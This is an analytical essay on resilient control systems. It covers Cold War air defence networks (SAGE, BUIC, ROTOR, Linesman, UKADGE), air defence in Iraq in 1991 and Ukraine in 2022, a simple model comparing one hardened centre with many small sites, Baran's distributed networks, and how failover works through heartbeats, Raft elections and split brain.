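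NORAD named it TRACE (Transportable Automated Control Environment) and in September asked for 38 units. The units would have used 114 locations and replaced SAGE completely. NORAD thought 28 long-range radars could also close, but the rest would have stayed at fixed sites. McNamara praised the idea as imaginative but declined to fund any control system beyond BUIC in the next budget.

In January 1963, however, he asked the Air Force to study air defence up to 1975. He said he wanted a ground network with low fixed costs that could grow or shrink with the bomber threat. The study, finished in May, recommended replacing SAGE with aircraft that carried radar and controllers, and with an improved BUIC at 46 sites, each taking data from ten radars. In November, the department postponed a decision on the improved BUIC.

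In the summer of 1964, ADC made another proposal, PAGE (Primary Automated Ground Environment). The version it preferred had 39 sets of equipment, 35 in control centres and four in combat centres, and did not include SAGE. A smaller version had 33 sets and also used the civil aviation authority's radars. The Air Force sent the smaller version to the Department of Defense, and the Joint Chiefs supported it. Eugene Fubini, the department's assistant secretary for research and engineering, doubted the cost estimates, and his office believed that PAGE might cost $200 million.

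PAGE would have replaced the primary controller and its fallback with a single network of similar small centres, which would have directed the defence every day and kept operating with whichever centres survived an attack. Transistor computers had made this practical. Staff would also have used the same equipment in peace and war. But the SAGE centres already existed, and keeping some of them avoided buying a complete replacement.

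The department chose to keep them. On 17 November 1964 it ordered 14 BUIC II sites instead of 34, followed by 19 of the improved version, now called BUIC III, which would begin replacing the BUIC II sites in 1967. Twelve direction centres would remain, and SAGE would stay the primary system until at least mid-1969. According to McMullen, the department had concluded that this combination would be about as effective as PAGE and cost considerably less.

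The five-radar limit also more or less settled the old argument about numbers in Canada's favour. According to FortWiki, the limit meant that two BUIC II sites would have been needed to replace one direction centre. The Air Force ended up with 13 sites for 14 direction centres. Even an intact backup could therefore be expected to handle only part of a lost direction centre's work.

### Control from the air

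An enemy with enough accurate missiles could destroy any fixed site, large or small, if it chose to attack the defences first. In October 1962 ADC asked for an aircraft that could do the work of a BUIC site. To save money, only a few would patrol in peacetime, at stations chosen at random, and the rest would wait on the ground ready to leave within 5 to 15 minutes. The 1963 study of air defence proposed a fleet of 42. By then the Air Force called the project AWACS, for Airborne Warning and Control System.

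An aircraft of this kind would carry its own radar, so it would not depend on ground stations that might be gone. But the radar had to work over land, and ADC's existing radar aircraft were useful only over water because echoes from the ground hid the targets. The Navy and the Air Force's aircraft developers believed that engineers could solve this problem, while MITRE and the Electronic Systems Division did not. In October 1963 the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board recommended making no commitment until someone had demonstrated such a radar.

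The Air Force then postponed the aircraft until after 1970. Fubini revived the idea of an earlier version in 1965, and ADC hoped for a working fleet by 1972. Airborne control therefore could not help during the 1960s, the period the small ground centres had to cover.

### How BUIC ended

BUIC III had about twice the capacity of BUIC II and could take data from ten radars. Burroughs reused much of the earlier equipment, but its first estimate of $27.8 million was $13 million above the planned cost. The department reduced the programme to $15.6 million. Some sites also needed new buildings. WSP, a consultancy that the North Carolina National Guard hired in 2020 to document the former station at Fort Fisher, dates the station's BUIC III operations building to 1967.

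By the beginning of 1970, 13 systems were working in the United States and two in Canada, according to FortWiki, making 15 of the 19. The one at Port Austin, Michigan, lost its role that January. Two of the older BUIC II computers had gone to the war in Southeast Asia, one as the primary controller at a site in Vietnam and the other as its alternate in Thailand.

Most of the BUIC centres closed on 1 January 1974, during wider cuts to the defences against bombers. Their radar stations generally stayed open and continued to supply data to SAGE. Keno in Oregon kept its backup computer until 1977. Tyndall in Florida and St Margarets in New Brunswick kept theirs until 1983, when new regional control centres began to replace SAGE and the remaining BUIC centres. SAGE, which McNamara's advisers had wanted to keep only for use before a battle, outlasted most of its wartime backup by about nine years.

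## How did other air defence networks fare?

No enemy attacked SAGE or its backup, BUIC, so the American argument over bunkers and dispersed centres ended without a test. Other countries faced the same choice. Britain put its air defence controllers in bunkers, then in one unprotected building, then in several linked sites, and no enemy attacked those either. Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine in 2022 had to use their existing networks in war.

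### Britain's bunkers and the building at West Drayton

In the early 1950s, the British government began building ROTOR, a radar and control network to defend against Soviet bombers. To get it working quickly, engineers reused wartime radars. The radar stations reported by telephone and telex to control stations, most of which were underground. A three-level bunker at Kelvedon Hatch in Essex, built in 1952 and 1953, housed a Sector Operations Centre, which directed the air battle over one part of the country. The bunker at Holmpton, a radar station in Yorkshire, was about 100 feet underground and had 35,000 square feet of floor space.

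Better radar soon made much of this unnecessary. In 1954 the Royal Air Force began installing the Type 80, which was accurate enough for controllers to guide fighters from the radar station. Nine master stations and some secondary radars replaced ROTOR's radars and command centres, and Kelvedon Hatch became a shelter for regional government. Britain had paid to harden a level of control that it needed for only a few years, and the American Super Combat Centers risked the same waste.

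Britain then centralised its air defence under Linesman, the military half of a joint project with civil air traffic control. The civil half was called Mediator. According to *Appendix Two*, a local history page from the Isle of Wight, the planners wanted to simplify the distributed system by having five large radar sites feed one control centre, which would have a complete picture of British airspace and could direct aircraft nationally. The centre, known as L1, stood at West Drayton, just north of Heathrow, and had no protection against attack. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister told the Commons that its computers would occupy about 1,600 square yards.

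The planners had expected military and civilian controllers to share a second site at Prestwick in Scotland, but the government completed only one Linesman centre, L1. One centre might have seemed enough at the time. King's College London's *The Next Battle of Britain* describes a 1960s proposal to concentrate on defending the bases that Britain's nuclear deterrent needed, including nine airfields and 16 missile sites. If officials expected a war to start with nuclear missiles, a control centre that survived the first hour would have had little left to defend. Linesman would then have been useful mainly in peacetime, which is also how Robert McNamara's advisers came to see SAGE.

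But Linesman was late, becoming fully operational only in March 1974. By then, British planners again thought an enemy might attack the country from the air. Critics objected that losing L1 alone would remove national control, and that the coastal radars were even easier to hit. In SAGE, neighbouring sectors could at least take over from a lost one. The government diverted money meant for improving Linesman to a replacement, the United Kingdom Air Defence Ground Environment (UKADGE).

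UKADGE spread control over several sites that could take over from one another. A protected network carried voice and digital data between them and linked them to radar aircraft and Royal Navy ships. The improved UKADGE of the 1990s had a dozen long-range radars. Losing one site would therefore deprive the defence of that site's staff and equipment but not of the whole air picture.

Worry about West Drayton was one reason for the change, but the British might have dispersed control anyway. The improved UKADGE ran on VAX-11/780s, commercial computers small enough to install at many sites, whereas Linesman's machines had filled a large hall. Transistors had similarly made BUIC affordable. Planners also now expected a war in which bombers might attack for days, rather than one that missiles would decide at once. Britain's three designs therefore reflect what planners feared and could afford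 at different dates, and are little evidence of which would have survived.

### The levels of KARI

The French company Thomson-CSF built Iraq's network, KARI, which the Iraqis declared fully operational in 1987. The US Air Force's study of the 1991 air campaign, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), describes a hierarchy headed by an Air Defence Operations Centre in Baghdad, where commanders made the most important decisions. Below it were four sector operations centres, with a fifth in occupied Kuwait by January 1991. Each supervised up to six intercept operations centres, which guided fighters and assigned targets to missile batteries. More than 100 reporting posts supplied the information.

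Iraq put the sector and intercept centres of its air defence network, KARI, in hardened shelters. Landlines and microwave radio connected the centres, and staff could switch between the two. However, the important decisions still came from above, and *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, calls the system highly centralised.

Some of Iraq's weapons barely depended on KARI. According to *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, an article on the air power history site Balloons to Drones, the country's 8,000 or so anti-aircraft guns were reportedly outside the integrated system and meant to work independently. Their crews fired barrages in preset directions, so they didn't need anyone to assign them targets. Soldiers with heat-seeking missiles could also fire at aircraft they could see.

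KARI had serious weaknesses before anyone attacked it. Its designers had expected modest raids from Iran in the east or Israel in the west. Cover towards Saudi Arabia, where most of the American-led coalition's aircraft were based, was thin, and a gap between the western and central sectors led directly to Baghdad. The Iraqis had concentrated their radar-guided missiles around cities and important sites, leaving most of the country's airspace without any. They had also moved some SA-6 batteries from the army to guard selected places, which left forward units without their best anti-aircraft missile.

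The coalition attacked several levels of the network at nearly the same time. At 02.38 on 17 January 1991, American helicopters struck a group of radars near the Saudi border, according to another Balloons to Drones article. F-117 stealth aircraft then bombed sector and intercept centres. Drones that looked like fighter-bombers on radar flew towards Baghdad as decoys. Aircraft followed them carrying HARMs, missiles that home in on a radar's signal, so any crew that switched on its radar to track a drone became a target.

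During the war, coalition aircraft made more than 630 strikes on parts of KARI, nearly half of them in the first week. Almost a quarter were by A-10 ground-attack aircraft, which strafed reporting posts in remote areas during the first few days.

### Lost centres or silent radars?

Two laser-guided bombs hit the sector centre at Tallil, in southern Iraq, on the first day, and a third hit it on the second. American inspectors who visited after the war found that none had penetrated the operations area. The Iraqis nevertheless appear to have abandoned both this centre and the one in Kuwait soon after the attacks began. Why the staff left Tallil is unknown, but they may have expected the next bomb to get through the concrete.

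The sector centre at Kirkuk, in the north, is a better test of how much the centres mattered, because it was probably out of action for no more than a few days. It still could not cope with the American aircraft flying from Turkey against northern and central Iraq, and the defenders shot down none of them. The Americans were also suppressing the missile batteries there, which may partly explain the failure. The links between Iraqi centres were harder to cut than the coalition had expected, and some worked until the end of the war, but they became less useful as the coalition destroyed the radars and reporting posts that supplied them.

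A missile battery's crew could use its own fire-control radar to track an aircraft and guide a missile towards it. In principle, a crew could therefore have kept fighting without a sector centre. It is unclear whether Iraqi crews had the training or permission to do so, and even the coalition's planners did not fully understand how the intercept centres and batteries were connected. A crew with no outside warning would also have had to search for targets itself, leaving its radar on for longer and giving a HARM more time to find it. Losing the centres probably made the attacks on radars more effective, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

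The HARMs frightened more Iraqi crews than they hit. Their success rate was 25 to 30 per cent, counting every radar that went off the air for a while after a shot, including any that their crews had switched off as a precaution. But the crews became steadily less willing to guide their missiles. In the last four weeks of the war they fired nearly 480 radar-guided missiles, and coalition aircrews judged that only about 15 per cent were guided. Radar-guided missiles shot down or damaged eight coalition aircraft in the first six days of the war and five in the remaining 37 days.

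Attacks on radars probably mattered more to the missile batteries than the loss of control centres, because a crew can still guide a missile without its control centre but not if it is afraid to use its radar.

The centres mattered more to the fighters, because Iraqi pilots relied on controllers on the ground to direct them, and most reacted poorly once a fight began. By 25 January the Iraqi air force was flying fewer than five sorties a day. The loss of ground control explains only part of this decline, and the fighters might have stayed on the ground even with every sector centre working. Iraqi pilots had generally avoided air combat in the war with Iran, and in 1991 their commanders seem to have intended from the start to keep most aircraft safe in shelters.

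The weapons that had never depended on KARI did the most damage. Iraqi forces destroyed 38 of the coalition's fixed-wing aircraft and damaged 48, and guns and heat-seeking missiles accounted for 71 per cent of the total. The coalition could not disable thousands of gun crews by bombing a few centres, so it had its pilots fly above the roughly 12,000 to 15,000 feet that the heat-seeking missiles could reach. Unguided bombs were less accurate from that height, but the gunners could do little against the aircraft dropping them. Iraq's independent weapons kept much of the low airspace dangerous, but they lost the airspace above it and had no way to concentrate on a particular raid.

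The collapse is weaker evidence against central control than it looks, because Iraq would probably have lost the air war however its control centres were arranged. Coalition aircraft flew about 69,000 fighter and attack sorties, compared with about 430 by the Iraqis, and coalition crews were much better trained. The US Department of Defense described the defences around Baghdad as denser than those of most Eastern European cities during the Cold War, but Balloons to Drones questions whether the whole network deserved that reputation. The Air Force's researchers also had no access to Iraqi records, so their explanation of why Iraqi crews held back is inferred from the crews' actions.

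### What moving saved in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces relied more on moving their weapons than on protecting their control centres. They had practised this since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to an article published by both Lawfare and the University of Maryland's CISSM. They began moving important air defence equipment and ammunition a week before the invasion of 24 February 2022 and sped up in the final 72 hours before it. Later they often operated missile batteries as small "pop-up" units with few support vehicles, which made them harder to find.

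According to an early assessment of the war by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, dispersal saved Ukrainian arsenals, aircraft and air defences from the first wave of strikes (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2022). By contrast, the Russians attacked 75 per cent of static defence sites within 48 hours, though the figure does not show how many were destroyed.

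Bronk, Reynolds and Watling (2022) report in *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, a fuller RUSI study, that the Russians attacked more than 100 radar sites, bases, ammunition stores and positions occupied by mobile missile units in the first three days. Most of the air defence targets Russian aircraft hit were fixed radars and outdated missile sites. Among the mobile systems, the only serious damage was to S-300 units that had too little warning to move or could not move because they lacked spare parts. Ukraine therefore needed intelligence and maintenance, as well as vehicles, to protect its mobile launchers.

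From early March, Russian aircraft could operate over Ukrainian-held territory only at very low altitude, because enough of the mobile missile systems had survived to make flying higher too dangerous.

### What lost coordination cost

Not all of the surviving missile units could fight right away. Russian jamming and decoys disrupted those north of Kyiv especially badly, strikes had destroyed or damaged long-range warning radars across the country, and many units were still changing position. For the first few days, fighters had to defend most of Ukraine largely alone. Their Russian opponents had better radars and longer-range missiles and sometimes outnumbered them by 15 to two. The Ukrainian pilots probably shot down several Russian aircraft, but their own losses were serious.

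The missile units recovered during the second and third days, as crews reset their radars and moved to new positions. Missile crews and friendly fighters now shared the same sky, so commanders at first gave them different times to operate. On 3 March, after several friendly fire incidents, commanders gave each its own area instead. Separate areas need less minute-to-minute communication, but a fighter has to stop at the boundary even if its target crosses it.

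It is uncertain how much of this harm came from dispersal. Units that stayed in place would also have suffered from jamming and the loss of the warning radars, and they would have been easier to bomb. Bronk and colleagues interviewed only Ukrainian officials and officers, and they left out details of Ukrainian tactics and losses to protect the country's forces, so readers cannot calculate from their study how many missile units dispersal saved or how many fighters were lost while those units recovered.

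Russia's mobile air defences had the same problem more severely. They entered Ukraine without a working communications plan, and many became separated from the troops they were supposed to protect. They had orders to assume that anything flying was Russian. Their mobility kept them in the field, but they did little to stop Ukrainian aircraft, which could fly well beyond the front line for about a week and a half, until the Russian units reorganised.

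Russian mistakes also helped the Ukrainian missile units to survive. In the first days, most daylight bombing raids were flown by a single aircraft, usually dropping unguided bombs on a place that reconnaissance crews had mapped earlier. The Russians were poor at checking what they had hit and seldom went back. After two days they cut back their jamming because it was disrupting their own army's radios, which gave the relocated missile crews a chance to recover. Wavell Room, a British military discussion site, attributes the limited effect of the bombing largely to dispersal and partly to poor targeting and damage assessment.

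Russia did try to destroy Ukraine's air defences. Bronk and colleagues found that Russian aircraft flew around 140 sorties a day at the start of the invasion, as far as 300 kilometres inside Ukraine, and that air defences were their main target for the first three days. RUSI's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Russian Air Force* had earlier concluded that Russia left most of its combat aircraft unused. If that had been right, the survival of Ukraine's missile units would have been weak evidence about dispersal.

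The attackers in Iraq had far more precise weapons and followed up their strikes more thoroughly than Russia did in Ukraine, so comparing the two wars is not a fair test of fixed against mobile defences. Most of the Ukrainian evidence also concerns radars and launchers rather than control centres, which are harder to move because their staff need to stay in touch with everyone they direct. In its early assessment, RUSI warned the British Army that putting a headquarters in a civilian building was not enough to make it survivable.

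## When does one hardened centre beat many small backups?

A simple model can show whether one bunker or many small control centres would keep more capacity after an attack. The result depends most on the chance that a single missile destroys the bunker, and a modest change in that chance can reverse the result.

### One centre against twenty

Suppose a hardened centre can direct C interceptions at once, and each missile aimed at it has a probability p of destroying it. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, the centre survives m of them with probability (1 − p)^m. Its expected capacity, the average over many such attacks, is therefore C(1 − p)^m.

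The alternative is n small sites that can each direct c interceptions. The attacker aims at most one missile at each site, and each missile has a probability q of destroying its target. Each missile therefore removes qc interceptions on average, so after m missiles the sites can still direct an average of c(n − qm) interceptions.

In an invented example, one centre can direct 200 interceptions and 20 small sites can direct ten each. The Air Force specified ten interceptions for a BUIC II centre. The small sites have little protection, so q is 0.9.

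| Missiles | Centre, p = 0.05 | Centre, p = 0.5 | 20 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 190 | 100 | 191 |
| 5 | 155 | 6 | 155 |
| 10 | 120 | less than 1 | 110 |
| 20 | 72 | less than 1 | 20 |

The small sites lose an average of nine interceptions per missile. The centre's average falls by a fixed proportion with each missile, so it drops quickly at first and then more slowly. When p is 0.05, the two designs are almost level for the first five missiles, and then the centre does better. When p is 0.5, the centre is far behind after one missile and stays behind.

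If the other numbers stay the same, the centre does better from the first missile onward whenever p is below 0.045, which is q divided by n. If p is above about 0.11, the small sites do better in any attack of up to 20 missiles. Between those values, the centre does better only against heavier attacks. The centre is therefore worth considering in this example only if a missile has less than about a one in nine chance of destroying it.

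SAGE's planners could hardly have known p that precisely, and uncertainty about p also weakens the case for the bunker. A planner who thought 0.05 and 0.5 equally likely would expect the bunker to keep about 80 interceptions after five missiles, compared with 155 for the small sites. Better enemy missiles would make little difference to the small sites, because nine missiles in ten already destroy their targets in this example.

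### All or nothing

After five missiles at p = 0.05, both designs have an expected capacity of 155 interceptions. However, the centre has a 77 per cent chance of keeping all 200 and a 23 per cent chance of keeping none, while the small sites are certain to keep at least 150 because the attacker has fired at only five of them.

After 20 missiles, the centre has a 36 per cent chance of making 200 interceptions and a 64 per cent chance of making none, for an average of 72. The small sites average only 20, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. If ten interceptions would be useful, the small sites are much safer. If the defence needs at least 50, the centre is better, because the small sites have only a 4 per cent chance of providing that many.

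ADC never proposed relying on a single bunker. Ten bunkers with 20 interceptions each would also have a capacity of 200, and an attacker with 20 missiles could aim only two at each. At p = 0.05, the bunkers would keep about 180 interceptions on average. Even at p = 0.5, they would keep 50, compared with 20 for the unprotected sites. Hardening and dispersal therefore work well together, but money is the obstacle to combining them. The model compares designs of equal capacity, not equal price, and ADC had estimated that its bunkers would cost an extra $272 million.

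### What the model leaves out

The centre may depend on exposed radars and lines, as SAGE's planned bunkers would have. If all its radar data came through a cable junction that a missile had a 90% chance of destroying, p would in effect be 0.9, however well the centre itself was hardened.

Small sites can have the same problem. Suppose the 20 sites depended on four telephone exchanges, five sites to each, and could not operate without them. A missile aimed at an exchange would remove 45 interceptions on average instead of nine, and four missiles would leave the sites with 20 interceptions. BUIC's designers avoided part of this risk by putting the control centres at radar stations.

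Movement and concealment help the small sites. Under the TRACE proposal, a missile aimed at one of a centre's three locations would have had a one in three chance of finding the computer there, which would cut q from 0.9 to 0.3. After 20 missiles, the small sites could still make 140 interceptions instead of 20. A bunker cannot move, and an enemy is likely to notice its construction.

But staffing many sites costs more. If the budget for one centre paid for only 12 sites, they would start with 120 interceptions. The sites would never catch up with the centre at p = 0.05, although they would still lead after the first missile at p = 0.5.

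The 20 sites can also use their full capacity only if the bombers spread out evenly. A raid that passed through the areas of three sites would face at most 30 interceptions, whereas the centre could direct all 200 against it. Small sites could share the work without large computers, but only if the communications between them survived. In the control rule that Tseng and Anderson analysed, a system with 100 sensors and 100 actuators needs 120,000 multiplications at every step. A central machine has to do all of them, but in the simpler distributed layout no machine does more than 1,100.

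### Baran's networks

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, studied this question in the early 1960s. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after a nuclear attack.

He described three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub isolates them all. A decentralised network has several linked hubs, each serving its own group of stations, so an attacker has to destroy a few hubs to break up the network. In a distributed network, stations connect to their neighbours in a mesh like a grid of streets, with no hub.

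Baran measured survival as the percentage of stations that escaped destruction and could still communicate with the largest surviving group, so an undamaged station in a smaller group counted as lost. This measure is harsh on BUIC centres, which could fight alone, but it suits forces that have to act together.

He measured redundancy by dividing the number of links by the smallest number that could join every station. At level one, a network of 324 stations has 323 links, and cutting any of them splits the network. A network at level two has twice as many links. At level three, each station has about six links on average, because every link has two ends.

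Before simulating an attack, Baran considered how a clever enemy might aim, for example by trying to cut the network in half. If 32 links crossed the dividing line, the enemy would have to destroy all of them. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of success, the enemy would need 288 weapons, nine per link, for a better than 90 per cent chance of cutting the network. Even if the attack succeeded, almost half the original stations might still be able to work together.

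He therefore assumed that the worst case was an attack spread evenly over all the stations. In his example, 2,000 weapons are fired in two equal salvos at 1,000 stations, again with a 50 per cent chance of success. The first salvo destroys half the stations, so each weapon in the second has only a 25 per cent chance of destroying a working station. Similarly, an enemy who fired a second missile at each of the 20 small sites, without knowing which had survived, would waste most of those missiles.

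Baran then simulated attacks on a grid of 18 by 18 stations, raising each station's chance of destruction from zero to 100%. He looked for losses from broken communications beyond the stations destroyed outright. At a redundancy level of about three, these additional losses were negligible even under very heavy attack, and more links brought little benefit. However, each network had a breaking point, beyond which a slightly heavier attack made it fall apart quickly. A designer still had to estimate how heavy the attack would be.

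The links did not have to be reliable. When every station was intact, links that were out of action half the time did little harm. Even with 40 per cent of the stations destroyed, unreliable links worked almost as well as perfect ones. This favoured buying many cheap links over protecting a few expensive ones.

These results assume that a message can take any surviving path and that the links have room for all the traffic. Baran also tested a more common arrangement, in which each pair of stations had three separate paths chosen in advance. It did much worse, even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable. Suppose a path runs through ten relay stations, each with an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The whole path then survives only 11 per cent of the time, and at least one of three such paths survives 29 per cent of the time. A flexible network can do better because it can combine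 the surviving parts of all three paths into one route.

A map of the links can therefore be misleading. In a companion volume, Baran described a large existing network, nicknamed the spider web, that looked densely connected, but its switches allowed so few routes that it behaved almost like two separate networks laid on top of each other.

Baran let each station choose routes for itself because a single routing centre would be, in his words, a "very attractive target". Every message carried a count of how many times it had been passed on. If messages from a distant station arrived over one link with a lower count than over the others, that link was probably the shortest route back. The receiving station used that link for its own messages to the distant station, or the next best link if the first was busy or destroyed. Baran called this "hot-potato" routing.

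In a simulation of 49 stations that began with no information about one another, the method soon found efficient routes and handled traffic at about half the links' capacity. The network was much smaller than the one in the attack simulations. The result supports the claim that a network can operate without a routing centre, but it does not show that a badly damaged network could carry wartime traffic.

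Coordination also takes more than the ability to communicate. In *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965), Baran pointed out that an all-out nuclear response needs only the word "go", while a more flexible response needs far more surviving communications. Directing fighters against a moving raid is much closer to the flexible case. A network that could deliver an order to attack might therefore still be too damaged to let 20 small sites share control of a battle.

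Baran made the general argument for many cheap parts in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962). Adding parts can increase reliability exponentially, provided that damage to one part is roughly independent of damage to the others. In the invented example, the chance of losing all 20 small sites to 20 missiles is 12 per cent. With 40 sites and 40 missiles, it is 1.5 per cent, as long as no common-cause failure disables them all.

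### Random faults in power and water systems

Random faults hit the hub only by chance, whereas missiles can be aimed at it, so the case for distributing control depends on how often the hub fails and how well the rest of the system works without it.

*Impact of Cyber Failures on Operation and Adequacy of Multi-Microgrid Distribution Systems* (Barani, Vadlamudi and Farzin, 2022) simulated five connected microgrids, which are small electricity networks with their own generators and batteries. A central controller coordinated all five, and each also had a local controller. If the central controller failed, every microgrid disconnected from the rest and used its own power. If a local controller failed, its microgrid shut down completely. The simulation covered many simulated years of random failures and repairs, and measured the electricity customers needed but did not get.

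Realistic failures raised the total shortfall across the five microgrids to about 379 megawatt-hours a year, from about 296 with perfect controllers and communications. Shutdowns, mostly caused by failed local controllers, accounted for about 40 of the additional 83 megawatt-hours. Microgrids running alone, mostly because the central controller had failed, accounted for about 19. Losing the central controller did less harm because each microgrid could keep running without it, whereas nothing took over from a failed local controller.

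Barani and colleagues estimated that distributed control would cut the shortfall by about 21 per cent, which would remove nearly all the harm from control and communication failures. They ignored failures of the central and local controllers and assumed that the remaining equipment could do the same job perfectly, rather than simulating a distributed controller. A perfect standby for each controller would give much the same result, so the figure is an upper limit for either remedy and does not show which is better. The researchers recommend both as options and say that their failure rates need further study.

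The network's power supply was also a bigger weakness than its control, because even a perfect controller can do little without electricity to distribute. Switches that isolated faults inside the microgrids reduced the shortfall by about 12 per cent, and adding a second power supply brought the total reduction to 72 per cent.

*Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (Logan, Stürmer and colleagues, 2022) compares central and distributed control in a simulated water system with two pumps and five valves. The central controller used a model of the whole system to predict the effects of different commands and choose the best. In the distributed version, each pump and valve had its own controller, and the controllers exchanged proposed settings before acting. The researchers gave each method a penalty score that combined energy use with failure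 to deliver the required flow.

When nothing had failed, the central controller had the lowest cost over a 30-minute test, and the distributed version's was only slightly higher. The distributed version did best with four rounds of messages, and more rounds made it worse. Controllers trained by trial and error, each with information about the whole system, had the highest cost, 40 per cent above central control. A similar method that gave each controller less information did better.

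The researchers then cut a communication link at different moments in the test. The central controller lost contact with one pump and two valves and stopped taking them into account. The distributed controllers split into two groups, each with a pump, and kept cooperating within their group. The distributed version had a lower cost than the central one whenever the link was cut, although the difference almost disappeared when the cut came late, at a time of low demand. Another distributed method, in which pumps and valves bought and sold water flow, did worse than central control after the cut.

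The choice of which link to cut helped the distributed version, because each half of the system still had a pump and could work alone. A cut that left some valves without a pump would have been a harder test. The central controller also had no fallback for the equipment it could no longer reach. Ordinary water systems already control each pump and valve locally, and switching to local control after the cut might have reduced the difference between the two versions without requiring distributed control in normal operation.

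## How does control pass from a failed centre to a backup?

The comparison of one bunker with many small sites was based on the capacity left after an attack, assuming that whatever survived would take over. Taking over involves five steps, and failback adds a sixth.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Regular signals from the controller, or checks on its output | A suspicion that it has failed | A slow link looks like a dead controller |
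| Confirm | The suspicion and some independent evidence | A decision to switch or to wait | Staff wait too long, or act on a false alarm |
| Remove authority | The decision to switch | Devices that no longer obey the old controller | The old controller is out of reach and keeps sending commands |
| Update | Copied records and fresh sensor readings | A backup with current information | The latest records are missing |
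| Resume | Authority and current information | New commands | Commands change too suddenly, or the backup is overloaded |
| Fail back | A repaired controller and the backup's records | Normal operation | The two sets of records conflict |

BT, which connects Britain's 999 emergency calls, had trouble with several of these steps on 25 June 2023. According to Ofcom, the communications regulator, an error in a configuration file made call handlers' computers restart whenever a call arrived. BT could not find the cause, and after about an hour it tried to switch to its backup platform. The attempt failed because the instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure, and a partial fault became a total outage. BT got the backup running at 08.50, nearly two and a half hours after the trouble began. The backup still "struggled with demand", according to ITV News' *BT fined £17.5 million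 for 'catastrophic failure' of 999 call system* (2024), and the incident lasted until 16.56. A trade press report, *BT slapped with £17.5 million fine for 999 outage*, gives a figure of almost 14,000 failed call attempts.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

The controller in charge usually sends each backup a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If a backup doesn't receive a new heartbeat within a set time of the last one, called the timeout, it treats the controller as failed. A missing heartbeat may only be late, which is why Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls such timeouts "just a guess that something is wrong".

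A long timeout leaves the system without a controller for longer after a real failure, while a short one causes false failovers. *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (Shiozaki and Nakamura, 2025) measured both effects on five servers running Raft, a common method for a group of computers to elect a leader and keep identical records. A message's round trip between servers took 0.1 seconds, and the timeout was at its default of one second. In 1,000 trials in which the leader was stopped, the other servers took an average of 1.17 seconds to detect the failure and 0.25 seconds to elect a replacement, so the service stopped for 1.42 seconds.

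Another test cut the timeout to a tenth of a second and gradually lengthened the message delays, without stopping any server. Once the delay exceeded the timeout, the servers began holding elections to replace a leader that was still working. At one point they went about 15 minutes without a leader. Operators often respond by lengthening the timeout, but that can slow every later recovery, as *BALLAST* (2025) points out.

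Shiozaki and Nakamura propose instead that each backup continuously measure the message delay and set its timeout slightly above the average, with a larger margin when the delay varies more. This reduced the average interruption to 0.78 seconds. Detection became more than four times as fast, but elections took twice as long because several servers were more likely to become candidates at the same time and split the vote.

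Heartbeats must also be frequent enough to allow for lost messages. If 30 per cent go missing at random, sending six within each timeout gives a more than 99.9 per cent chance that at least one arrives.

The acceptable gap depends on what the system controls. *Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (Johansson, Pourvatan and colleagues, 2024) cites a limit of half a second for industrial processes. If the controller sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds and the backup reacts to the third missed heartbeat, detection takes about 150 milliseconds, leaving about 350 milliseconds for the rest of the handover.

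### Checking that the failure is real

Many Raft systems hold a preliminary vote before an election. A server whose timer has run out asks the others whether theirs have too, and it starts an election only if a majority say yes. When Shiozaki and Nakamura suddenly increased the message delay tenfold, servers with self-adjusting timeouts began a preliminary vote even though the leader was still working, but they called off the election when its heartbeats arrived during the vote. Servers with the short fixed timeout kept holding elections despite the preliminary vote, because the delay had caused most of their timers to run out together.

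A heartbeat also only shows that a controller is running. London's ambulance dispatch computer would have passed that test in October 1992 while it was sending ambulances to the wrong places. An AI controller that sent harmful commands on time would pass it too.

Checking a controller's output can detect some of these failures. *Contract-based Hierarchical Resilience Management for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haque, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each component has a "contract" that states what it must produce and by when. In a trial on a model conveyor belt that sorted coloured tokens, one contract required a component to report a token's colour and position within a set time. That check would catch a missing or late report, but not a wrong colour. If a component broke its contract, the software looked for a local remedy first and then passed the problem up a hierarchy,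 with a human operator as one possible last resort.

BT's call handlers could see that calls were dropping, but for the first hour the company did not know why. Staff can switch to a backup before they know the cause of a fault, as long as the backup is unlikely to share it.

### Majority votes

When a backup loses contact with the primary, either the primary or only the link between them may have failed. If the backup takes over when only the link has failed, both controllers are active at once, which is called split brain. If it waits when the primary has failed, the system has no active controller. According to Johansson and colleagues, some industrial systems disable the backup as soon as one of its two links to the primary fails. Others keep it ready and accept the risk that both controllers will become active if the second link fails too.

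A larger group of controllers can elect a leader by vote. Suppose a cut cable divides five controllers so that A, B and C can communicate only with one another, and D and E only with each other. A leader needs three votes, so A, B and C can elect one but D and E cannot. Two controllers can never win the same election, because any two groups of three drawn from the five share at least one member, and each member votes only once per election.

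D and E have to stop directing the whole system, even if one of them was the leader before the cut, because they cannot tell a broken cable from the destruction of A, B and C. If they wrongly assumed the others had been destroyed, the system would have two leaders.

The drawback of this rule is that D and E must also stop if the other three really have failed. A group of five controllers can therefore keep working after losing any two, but not three. That suits a computing service that rarely loses more than half its machines at once, but it would have suited air defence badly, because a missile attack might have destroyed most of the centres in minutes. Each BUIC control centre had its own area and could fight without the agreement of a majority.

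The minority can still operate if the designers have set local limits in advance. Suppose the five controllers share a power line that can carry 100 megawatts, and each has a standing allowance of 15. After the cut, D and E can use up to 30 megawatts between them without coordinating with the others. A, B and C must then keep their combined use to 70, even if D and E have failed and are using nothing. The two groups together cannot overload the line, but some of its capacity may go unused.

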